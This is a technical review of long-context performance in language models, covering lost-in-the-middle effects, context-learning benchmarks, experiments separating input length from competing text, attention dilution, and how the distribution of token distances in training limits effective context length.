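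*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, with the evidence placed at six evenly spaced depths. Models did best with the most recent text and struggled with both the middle and the earlier parts. On long inputs, many did better in the middle than at the start, so accuracy often rose with depth instead of following a U-shaped curve. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral 7B further on synthetic questions whose answers lay in segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model largely overcame the problem in the middle, which suggests that the original model's weakness there came more from its training than from its architecture.

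Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. *Lost in the Evidence?* (Parapar, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of questions, because a small sample can hide or exaggerate a position effect. Repeated sampling at several set sizes shows how many questions a study needs for its trend to stabilize. The paper also found that the effects of document order and number depend strongly on retrieval quality and the choice of model, so conclusions from experiments with one perfect document do not always apply to real systems.

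*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, November 2, 2026) reports that models' trouble with finding facts in the middle of long contexts has mostly disappeared. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they measured the size of the effect relative to the original paper, fitted a trend over release dates, and read off the value for September 30, 2026. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left. Trouble with the middle of long contexts was one of 22 expired findings, along with miscounting letters and inventing citations. Another 17 findings had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger.

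Suppose the original gap between evidence at the end of the input and evidence in the middle was 20 percentage points. The finding expires when the gap on the fitted trend line is 4 points or less. Queen and Zou say that an effect can stay strong in individual models after a claim has expired, because the test uses the trend line and not each model's result.

Retrieval from the middle of long inputs is no longer a general weakness, but a buyer would still be wise to test the particular model. In October 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance researchers identify cause of inconsistent long-context retrieval in DeepSeek models* reported that ByteDance's Seed team had identified a mechanism behind uneven retrieval from long inputs in DeepSeek's models.

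### Where the newest models stand

RULER compared the 17 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon accept about a million tokens, so passing at 128,000 would show only that they are reliable up to at least an eighth of that length.

Testing the rest takes many tokens. RULER's design needs 6,500 examples at each length, so a single round at a million tokens would take 6.5 billion. Testers therefore tend to use fewer tasks. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a public leaderboard built for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has only five, two of them from RULER. Mai and Attia looked for inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens and favoured tests on which recent models could still improve. They built the leaderboard because developers choose which benchmarks to report, which leaves the coverage of recent models patchy.

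Belcak's comparison of full inputs with file searching covers more recent models, though not the newest. On AA-LCR, with its 100,000 tokens of documents, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well reading everything at once as it did searching, while Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse reading everything than searching.

On RULER and BABILong, both models scored below the benchmarks' original pass marks when given the full input, even though they are far stronger than any model the benchmarks' makers could test in 2024. These scores don't show the length up to which the models are reliable, because there is only one score per benchmark rather than scores at different lengths. They do show that a recent model can still fail the old synthetic tasks when it has to read everything in one pass.

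Current models mostly no longer have trouble finding a fact in the middle of a long text, but tracking several items through one was still a problem, at least for models from early and mid-2026. Model makers have little reason to advertise a reliable length alongside the context window, since it would nearly always be shorter.

### Learning from the input

In all of these tests, the model answers a question with a fact from the text, or a few facts put together. People also give models long inputs to teach them something, such as the rules of an unfamiliar game, the manual for a new product, or the laws of a fictional country. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context learning. The benchmark has 500 contexts written by experts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. In one task, the model gets the technical documentation for a fictional drone delivery service and must turn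 an operator's plain-English instructions into commands in exactly the format the documentation prescribes.

The experts invented the material, altered existing material, or took it from obscure or very recent sources, so that a model could not already know it. Without the contexts, the tested model solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. So the no-evidence score, in ONCU's terms, is close to zero, and nearly every success must come from the input.

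Ten leading models solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. The inputs averaged only 10,400 tokens, about 1 percent of a million-token window, and the longest was 65,000. Yet the same models could find a planted sentence in a far longer text. GPT-5.1 is several versions behind OpenAI's current models, so today's best scores may well be higher.

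Some of the low score comes from strict marking. Each task has a checklist with an average of 16.6 items. If a task counts as solved only when the answer meets every item, a model that met each item 90 percent of the time, independently, would solve about 17 percent of tasks. Just over half of the tasks also depend on the solution to an earlier one. For both reasons, a score of 17 percent does not mean that the models absorbed only 17 percent of what they read.

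It also does not show that length caused the failures. In the hardest category, models must work out a pattern from experimental data or reason about a simulated environment. This category had an average solve rate of 11.8 percent and the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, but it is also the only one that requires discovering a rule instead of applying one, which is probably the greater difficulty. Dou and colleagues did not run the equivalent of Xia's evidence-alone condition, which would be hard to construct for many of these tasks because a complete legal system or rulebook is itself the evidence. They attributed a large proportion of the errors to models ignoring what the context contained, and the rest partly to weak reasoning over long text and poor instruction-following.

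*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods of selecting and organising text on CL-bench and found limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt. This suggests that the main difficulty is not locating the right passages, because these methods should help a great deal with that.

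## Is it length itself, or what the added text contains, that defeats models?

Most tests of reliable length add text around the same question. This changes both the number of tokens and the content, so either could cause a drop in score. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to add tokens with no content, or keep the length fixed and change the content. One paper has tried each approach, and the two papers reached opposite conclusions.

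### Adding 30,000 tokens that contain nothing

Du, Tian and colleagues argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) that length itself harms performance. They took short problems that models usually solve and rearranged each so that the evidence came first, then up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays, then the question. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, short programming exercises, and adding up three of 50 listed variables. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

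To check that the models could still find the evidence, the team asked them in separate runs to copy the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems correctly, as many as with no essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent.

Copying the evidence on request doesn't prove that a model used it when answering, because the two runs had different instructions. In the multiple-choice runs, the model had to reply immediately with the number of an option. When the team had Mistral first copy the evidence and then solve the mathematics problems from the copy alone, its score at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. This result doesn't show whether length or the essays' content had lowered the score, because working from the copy removed both.

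The team then reduced the distraction in stages. They replaced the essays with whitespace, then placed the whitespace in front of both the evidence and the question, and finally blocked attention to the added tokens. Position numbers still counted the hidden tokens, so the question stood 30,000 positions after the evidence with nothing visible in between. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 added tokens, Llama first and Mistral second.

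| Task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before both | Hidden tokens between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 variables | 85, 66 | 48, 28 | 20, 17 | 50, 34 |
| School mathematics | 12, 34 | 7, 30 | 7, 8 | 20, 15 |
| Multiple choice | 24, 20 | 20, 14 | 19, 10 | 21, 12 |
| Programming | 48, 35 | 32, 11 | 18, 10 | 50, 8 |

The smallest loss with hidden tokens was in Mistral's programming score, which fell 7.9 points from 34.8 percent. Each experiment ran only once, so differences of a few points may be noise. Essays lowered scores more than whitespace in all eight comparisons, so content mattered here too. Essays lowered scores most on the variables task, whose evidence already contains competing text, since 47 of the 50 variables are irrelevant to any one question.

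Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. The team tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude 3 model by adding only whitespace, and at 30,000 tokens nearly every loss was 7 points or less. Gemini's mathematics score rose by 6 points. The exception was Claude's multiple-choice score, which fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so many of its replies were probably in a format the grader did not accept.

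### Keeping the length and changing the content

Yinuo Liu, in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, used a simpler task. Each input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu built four versions of every input:

- a short one with only the evidence and the question;
- a neutral one, filled out with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence;
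- a competing one, filled out with statements of the same form, each giving a code for something drawn from a list of 51 nouns;
- a hidden one, with filler that the model cannot attend to but that still counts towards the positions, as in Du's test.

The last three are the same length and have the evidence in the same place. Liu recorded the probability p that the model gave to the right code and computed the added loss, ln(p_short / p), which is zero if the filler did no harm. The results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, at 32,000 tokens, except that the accuracy range for competing statements covers inputs from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

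| Filler | Accuracy | Median added loss | Probability of the right code divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 96–99% | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Neutral, hidden | 48–54% | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Competing statements | 11–21% | 4.76 | 117 |

Neutral text also barely lowered accuracy in three of the other four models, though Liu tested those only up to 4,000 tokens. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, had already fallen to 91 percent accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

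### Questions with more than one right answer

Ambiguity, rather than distraction, explains the fall to between 11 and 21 percent. The competing statements draw their nouns at random, so some of them give the river a different code. Nothing marks one statement as the true one, so the question then has several equally good answers. A perfect reader would divide its probability evenly among them, and with n rival codes its added loss would be ln(1 + n). The table compares that figure with Qwen2.5-1.5B's actual loss at 2,048 tokens.

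| Rival codes for the river | Measured added loss | Even split among all the codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

In longer inputs, the ambiguity accounts for most of the loss. An input of 32,768 tokens contains about 50 rival codes on average, so splitting probability evenly among the codes would give a loss of about 3.9, compared with the measured 4.76. At 8,000 tokens, an even split would give about 2.6, compared with the measured 2.82. The model did worse than an even split at both lengths, as it would if it often put most of its probability on one of the rivals.

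Statements that shared only the form of the evidence had very little effect. In inputs with no rival code, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent, and the number of same-form statements about other things explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in loss. This result covers only inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, because every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival code.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Fifty decoys with a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100 percent. When one of the 50 instead repeated the evidence sentence with another number, accuracy fell by about a third, and two such decoys cut it by about two thirds. Guessing at random between the equally good answers would cut accuracy by half with one such decoy and by two thirds with two.

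Contradictions do occur in real inputs. A folder of contract drafts may contain five different delivery dates, and a model that picks the wrong one has failed. But a person could choose by checking when each draft was written, and Liu's inputs contain no such clue. The experiment therefore shows how contradictory text affects a model, but we can learn less from it about text that merely resembles the evidence.

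### Attention on the evidence

Liu's explanation starts with softmax, which gives each token attention in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. Because the weights sum to one, every added token reduces the attention left for the evidence, and a high-scoring token reduces it far more.

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10, and every neutral token scores 0. Raising e to these scores gives about 22,026 for the evidence and 1 for each neutral token. A distracting token that looks just like the evidence also scores 10.

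| Neutral tokens | Rivals | Share of attention on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 17% |

In this example, one rival takes as much attention as 22,026 neutral tokens, and 30,000 neutral tokens more than halve the evidence's share. This effect, called softmax dilution, depends on the gap between the evidence's score and the neutral tokens' scores. If the neutral tokens scored −3 instead of 0, 30,000 of them would still leave the evidence with 94 percent of the attention. To keep the share constant while the neutral text grows thirtyfold, the gap has to widen by ln 30, or 3.4. A model that scores unrelated text low enough can therefore ignore a lot of it, but this doesn't help against a rival that scores as high as the evidence.

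For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that put the most attention on the evidence in short inputs. In those inputs, the heads put an average of 51 to 77 percent of their attention on the evidence, depending on the model. Competing statements reduced this to between 17 and 31 percent. Liu then fitted straight lines to predict the added loss in 126,473 trials across five models. The logarithm of 1/a, where a is the share of attention on the evidence, explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance, while the logarithm of input length explained 2 to 8 percent.

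This comparison may understate the effect of length, because all of those trials used inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, only a fourfold range. In tests of two models between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance and length 2 or 3 percent, but that is also a fourfold range. Attention explained only 2 to 10 percent in inputs without a rival code, so most of its predictive power comes from the contradictions.

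The relationship also has a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share of attention on the evidence fell to about 35 percent, after which the loss rose steeply. A model could therefore seem unaffected by added text, then fail suddenly when a little more is added. Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers, so the link between low attention and failure may not be causal.

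### Hidden text is not the same as no text

Liu also repeated Du's hidden-token test. The result held up on multiple-choice questions, where two models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens. But on the code lookup, hiding the neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it at all. The total length was the same in both cases, so length can't explain the drop. Liu attributes it to the long gap in positions between visible tokens, which doesn't occur in training because the model can see the tokens at every position in between.

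This is a good reply for lookups, but it only partly answers Du's results on harder tasks. The relevant comparison is a small one, with Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Visible neutral text again did the least harm. But whitespace, which had done no harm at 2,048 tokens, lowered scores by 23 points. Liu accepts that some forms of length hurt reasoning, and did not test visible neutral text on these questions beyond 4,096 tokens. Thousands of spaces in a row may be, like hidden tokens, an input that models rarely see in training. If so, neither measures the effect of ordinary length.

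That leaves Du's essays, which are ordinary text and hurt performance the most. Liu's neutral fillers were random numbers, random words and a repeated sentence. None of these is connected prose, so they may be unusually easy for a model to ignore.

### Ordinary prose and indirect questions

A lookup such as the river's code is also easy because the question repeats the wording of the evidence. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses question and evidence pairs that share almost no words. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted evidence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, a model has to connect the museum with the city. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored no more than half of what they scored on short inputs.

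The team also kept the evidence within the last 2,000 tokens and changed only the total length. On questions that needed two linking steps, scores still fell as the input grew. This is better evidence for a length effect than Du's hidden tokens, because the added text was visible and the distance between evidence and question stayed the same. Dilution would explain the drop even if none of the added text competed with the evidence. When the evidence shares no words with the question, its attention score is probably only a little above that of ordinary text, so a few thousand more tokens could be enough to make the model miss it.

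Small models still have this trouble. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7 percent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 percent at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6 to 4.0 percent. On a question-answering task from RULER, the same two models lost only 9 or 10 points over that range.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on variations of the needle-in-a-haystack task. Chroma sells retrieval software, which is more useful if models handle long inputs badly, but it published its code. Chroma objects that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's question-and-needle pairs also require outside knowledge, such as the location of a museum. In its own tests, it varied how closely the planted sentence resembled the question, which it measured by averaging similarity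 scores from five embedding models.

On short inputs, the stronger models answered correctly even when the evidence sentence bore little resemblance to the question. As the input grew, scores fell faster for these low-resemblance sentences. Each question and its evidence stayed the same at every length, so harder questions did not cause the decline.

Chroma then added sentences that nearly answered the question. If the evidence gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, a near-answer might give the best tip from a college professor. One such sentence lowered scores and four lowered them further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Unlike Liu's rival codes, these sentences could be told apart from the evidence by careful reading, so wrong answers were real errors. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident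 but wrong one.

In another test, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. All 18 models did better on average with the shuffled version than with the original essays. The two versions contain the same sentences and are nearly the same length, so the difference comes from the coherence of the text. This result is also a reason to doubt that Liu's random words and repeated sentences are good substitutes for ordinary documents.

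In Chroma's tests, models' scores fell as inputs got longer even when the text contained no near-answers, and the company attributes this to input size. But it had written many of the planted sentences to fit the main theme of the surrounding text, so longer inputs also contained more passages on the same theme. Chroma checked that none of these passages answered the question. It does not claim to explain why performance falls.

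Chroma also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did much better on the extracts, including models that reasoned before answering. The gap is large enough to matter in practice, but the comparison can't show whether length or content caused it, because the full histories also contained some messages that looked relevant but weren't.

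### How the evidence is spread out

Inputs also vary in ways other than length and competing text. Qin and colleagues defined three more properties for the 6,550 questions in their LURCH collection. Let L be the length of the input, S the number of evidence tokens, and H the length of the stretch from the first evidence token to the last.

$$\text{Scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{Dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

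Scope is the share of the input that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Suppose a 10,000-token input contains two 100-token passages of evidence, one starting at token 1,000 and the other at token 6,000. The scope is 200/10,000, or 2 percent. There are 4,900 tokens between the passages and 9,800 non-evidence tokens in total, so the dispersion is 4,900/9,800, or 0.5. If the passages were next to each other, the scope would be the same but the dispersion would be zero.

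Reasoning depth is the largest number of steps that must happen one after another. To say which of two films came out first, a model looks up two release years and compares them. The lookups do not depend on each other, so the depth is two.

Qin and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of the four properties while accounting for differences across tasks and models. The table shows how much the expected score changes when one property moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a task and the others stay fixed.

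| Property | Change in expected score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 |
| Input length | −1.66 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 |

The same increase in length lowered scores by 2.01 points when the evidence was widely dispersed and by 1.13 points when it was not. Qin and colleagues call the first a sharp decline and the second relatively stable, which overstates a difference of less than one point. Gaps were wider when difficulties were combined, and questions with high scope and high dispersion scored 6.5 points below those that were low on both.

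These are associations in existing questions, and Qin and colleagues did not test them by moving the evidence. The estimate of reasoning depth is also rough, since the two AI models that mapped the reasoning agreed on depth for only 65.6 percent of the questions. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, greater scope was associated with higher scores.

### Moving the decoys at a fixed length

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) changes the arrangement directly. The input is a list of words, about 128,000 tokens long, and the model must find the only run of five neighbouring words in alphabetical order. Jain and Velingker then added eight decoys, runs of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair, either scattered through the list or clustered around the true run. They repeated the test with words from real documents, where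 the run was six to ten words long and the input as long as 365,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each model's reasoning set to high.

| Words | Model | No decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 1 | 98 |
| Random | GPT-5.4 | 62 | 0 | 70 |
| Random | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 2 | 64 |
| Real documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 49 | 93 |
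| Real documents | GPT-5.4 | 36 | 36 | 68 |
| Real documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 11 | 56 |

When the surrounding text was random words, scattered decoys defeated all three models, although the input was no longer than before and the question still had exactly one right answer. The same decoys did no harm when grouped together, perhaps because a cluster is conspicuous and a model can concentrate its checking there. In real documents, scattered decoys made little difference, so competing text does not always cause this collapse.

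The number of tokens was also a poor guide to how much work a task required. Jain and Velingker filled the same 128,000 tokens with 60,000 short words instead of 26,000 longer ones, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92 to 10 percent. Asking for the longest ordered run, instead of one with a given length, cut Opus 4.6's score on random words from 97 to 23 percent. To find the longest run, a model has to check the whole list and remember the longest run so far.

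The models most often failed because they ran out of room to reason. They could write at most 16,000 tokens in the main tests. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score without decoys from 62 to 92 percent, so some of the zeros in the table may reflect the limit more than an inability to use the input. But whatever the limit, GPT-5.4 scored lower on the harder versions than on the basic task.

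### What each side can still claim

Two results still support Du's view that length itself hurts models. Small models got worse at reasoning, coding and arithmetic when Du's team added ordinary essays, even with the evidence in one piece at the start of the input. In NoLiMa's fixed-distance test, added text also lowered scores although the evidence did not move. But the results from hidden tokens no longer isolate the effect of length, because hiding text can do more harm than showing it.

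There is little evidence that length hurts the newest models. *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over networks of linked items in long inputs, compared inputs of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent at all three lengths. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 64 to 60 percent, but there were too few trials to rule out chance. The type of filler (essays, code or Wikipedia text) made no obvious difference either. However, the shortest input was already 200,000 tokens, so the test would not show any harm that occurs at shorter lengths.

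Liu's side can argue that neutral text, up to 32,000 tokens, barely lowers a small model's score when the model looks up a fact whose wording matches the question. It can also argue that content changes scores at a fixed length, and other experiments support this. *MUDDLE* (2026) added documents to a source text and found that on-topic documents without the answer lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini slightly more than random documents of the same length, which left the score close to what it was with no added documents. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) held the length and number of passages fixed and found that passages resembling the evidence can stop a model from choosing the right one. None of this shows that length is harmless when a model has to reason, or when the question and the evidence share no words.

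An experiment could settle the question by giving current models a reasoning task, surrounding the evidence with ordinary prose that does not compete with it, and lengthening that prose to several hundred thousand tokens. None of these studies did so. The answer affects which text to cut when there is too much. If length itself lowers accuracy, removing any 50,000 irrelevant tokens should help. If competing text is the cause, removing that much unrelated material may achieve nothing, while deleting one outdated draft of a contract could correct the answer.

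## Why do models end up using less than their window?

A model learns to use distant text from training examples in which that text helps predict the next token. Such examples are scarce, partly because long distances between tokens occur less often than short ones, and partly because nearby text is usually enough to predict the next token. Researchers have tested these explanations by training small models with different windows, changing how trained models encode token positions, and training a large model on more long text.

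### Counting distances

A training window of T tokens contains T − d pairs of tokens at distance d, so longer distances occur less often. In a window of 8 tokens, distance 1 occurs seven times and distance 7 occurs once, between the first and last tokens. Distances of 4 or more make up 10 of the 28 pairs. In a long window, the longer half of the distances accounts for about a quarter of the pairs, and the longest quarter for about a sixteenth.

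Short documents make long distances rarer still, because a 300-token document contains no pair of tokens 1,000 places apart. If ℓ is the length of each training sequence, the number of times distance d occurs in the whole training set is

$$f(d) = \sum_{\text{sequences}} \max(\ell - d,\ 0)$$

The table applies this to 16 tokens of training text, divided in three ways.

| Distance | One 16-token sequence | Two 8-token sequences | One of 8 tokens and two of 4 |
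|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

All three columns contain the same amount of text, and distance 1 occurs almost equally often in each. Distance 7 occurs nine times in the first column and once in the last.

In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the distances between pairs of tokens in SlimPajama, a widely used 627-billion-token dataset. With a training window of 2,048 tokens, less than 20 percent of the distances were 1,024 or more, and less than 5 percent were 1,536 or more. If every document had filled the window, the figures would have been about 25 and 6 percent. Most of the imbalance at this window size therefore arises because any window contains fewer distant pairs than close ones, and a smaller part comes from short documents. Short documents probably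 matter more for much longer windows. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026) reports that sequence lengths in one developer's internal training data, which ran up to 512,000 tokens, roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which most sequences are far shorter than the longest.

The distance between tokens matters because of how models represent position. Llama, Qwen and many other models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the model multiplies a query by a key, their positions affect the result only through the difference between them. If a distance rarely occurred in training, the model has therefore had little training in comparing queries with keys at that distance.

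### The same length after the same amount of practice

An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on SlimPajama for a trillion tokens each, one with a window of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. They tested each model after every 10 billion tokens of training by hiding four six-digit numbers in a long text and asking for them. They lengthened the text by 128 tokens at a time, running 500 tests at each length, until the model could no longer find at least two of the four numbers. They called the result the effective context length, which shows how much text the model can reliably handle on this one retrieval task.

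Both models reached a reliable length of 1,024 tokens after about 300 billion tokens of training. The model with the longer window reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion, while the other took about a trillion.

The counting argument predicts a gap of roughly this size. If every window is full, distance 1,400 occurs 2.1 times as often per training token with a 4,096-token window as with a 2,048-token one, and the shorter-window model needed about 2.5 times as much text. An and colleagues plotted reliable length against the number of times that distance had occurred in each model's training, and the two models' curves lined up. When either model reached a reliable length of 1,280 tokens, distance 1,280 had occurred about 100 billion times in its training.

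This comparison separates the effect of how often a distance appears in training from the effect of the total amount of training text, because the models had read different amounts of text when their reliable lengths matched. But it covers only two small models, with windows of at most 4,096 tokens. Repeating it for a model with a million-token window would require the lengths of its training documents, which developers rarely publish.

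This explanation also fits where the failures occurred. The question came at the end of the text, so numbers near the beginning were furthest from it. In every open model that An and colleagues list, failures were most common when the numbers were in the first third of the text. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128,000-token window, did much worse when the numbers were more than about 90,000 tokens before the question. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found a similar pattern by measuring input length relative to each model's window. As inputs approached the limit, models lost their advantage on information at the beginning and did best on information near the end. The longest distances between evidence and question, which are the rarest in training, are possible only when the input is close to the limit.

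### Borrowing well-trained positions

If a model handles long distances between tokens badly because they were rare in training, treating them as shorter distances might help. An and colleagues tested this with STRING, a method that changes the position numbers a trained model uses and needs no further training.

In a nine-token text, the distances from the last token back to each token, oldest first, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING treats 6, 7 and 8 as too rare to use. It subtracts 3 from the distances to the six oldest tokens, which gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. The fourth-newest token now has the same distance as the newest one, which would make it harder for the model to distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones. STRING therefore adds a small constant, 128 in the main tests, to the shifted distances, so that the most recent tokens, which keep their true distances, remain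 the closest.

For Llama 3.1, with its 128,000-token window, the shift is about 42,000, so the model treats a token 120,000 places back as if it were about 78,000 places back. The drawback is that some tokens now share a position. A token 50,000 places back gets the same distance as one about 8,000 back, and the model can tell them apart only by their content.

The table gives scores on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The InfiniteBench scores are averages over nine of its long-input tasks, including summarizing text, answering questions about novels and looking up values in lists.

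| Test | Model | Ordinary positions | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| RULER | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| RULER | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| RULER | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| InfiniteBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 52.5 |
| InfiniteBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 56.9 |

With STRING, both larger models passed RULER's 85.6 percent mark at 100,000 tokens. Without it, Llama 3.1 70B passed only up to 64,000. The smaller Llama's reliable length stayed at 32,000 because it still did badly on tasks such as finding the most common words. Most of Llama 3.1 70B's average gain on InfiniteBench, 8.2 of 11.6 points, came from one task, looking up a key in a long list, where its score rose from 2 to 76 percent.

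STRING is good evidence that the position signal was limiting these models. Both runs had the same weights, the same text and the same number of tokens competing for attention, so softmax dilution cannot explain the difference. It is less certain that the limit came from too little training at long distances. Distant text seldom helps prediction, so a model may learn to give it little weight, and STRING would partly undo that by making the text look closer. It would then improve retrieval even if the model had been trained equally often at every distance.

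### A theorem with strong assumptions

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, turned the argument into a lemma. Let p be the probability that a given pair of positions contributes to the training signal. They assume that p shrinks towards zero for long-range pairs, and that two gradients have fixed upper limits: B for how fast the loss changes with the pair's attention score, and G for how fast that score changes with the model's weights, θ. If each training step has size η, then after n steps

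$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[\theta_n - \theta_0] \rVert \le \eta\, n\, B\, G\, p$$

The left side is the size of the expected change in the weights. If p is close to zero, the weights barely move, and Mohsin and colleagues conclude that attention to distant tokens stays close to its random starting point.

The proof doesn't fully support the conclusion. It leaves out the gradient terms from all the other pairs. In a transformer, the same weights produce the queries and keys at every position, so training on nearby pairs also changes how the model attends to distant ones. The lemma is also about positions within the window, while the argument depends on distances between tokens. A token near the end of the window is close to every token that can attend to it, however rarely that position occurs.

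Even if the bound is taken at face value, it depends on n times p, the expected number of times the pair contributes. A pair that contributes in one step out of 1,000 has the same bound after a million steps as a pair that contributes in one step out of 10 has after 10,000. This agrees with An's finding that the number of encounters matters. It also suggests that more training can close the gap, so it gives little support to the team's claim that using less than the nominal window is a "mathematical necessity".

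### The cost of longer training windows

Training with longer windows from the start is the obvious remedy, but one drawback is that it takes more computing time. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. The largest model took 36 hours of processor time with the shortest window and 118 with the longest, for the same 10 billion tokens of text.

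Longer training windows also made the models worse beyond a certain length. The training text came only from books of at least 65,536 tokens, so longer windows gave the models longer stretches of connected text. Their prediction loss fell as the window grew to about 8,192 tokens, then rose. Scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice tests peaked at about 2,048 tokens. The pattern held for all four model sizes and for three methods of representing position.

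Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether length alone was responsible by filling the windows with 512-token passages from different books. The loss then stayed about the same at every window length, so both the improvement and the later harm required connected distant text. They argue that when the context supplies useful information, the model stores less of it in its weights, and so does worse when the context is missing.

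They also fine-tuned larger models, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions, each preceded by eight short documents. When tested without documents, models trained with documents on the question's subject scored 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than models trained with irrelevant ones. The models trained with relevant documents also depended more on whether the documents supported the right answer.

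None of these tests shows that longer training windows make a model worse at using long inputs, because the test texts were short:

| Test | Average length (tokens) | Best training window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news sentences) | 28 | 512 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA (predict a passage's last word) | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 135 | 2,048 |
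| WikiSPAN (Wikipedia text) | 504 | 8,192 |

The best training window tended to be longer for longer test texts. A possible explanation, simpler than stored knowledge, is that training on long stretches of one book gives the model little practice at predicting from a short beginning, which these tests require. In a 32,768-token stretch, only 1.6 percent of tokens have fewer than 512 tokens before them. The windows made of separate passages don't have this problem, because a new passage begins every 512 tokens.

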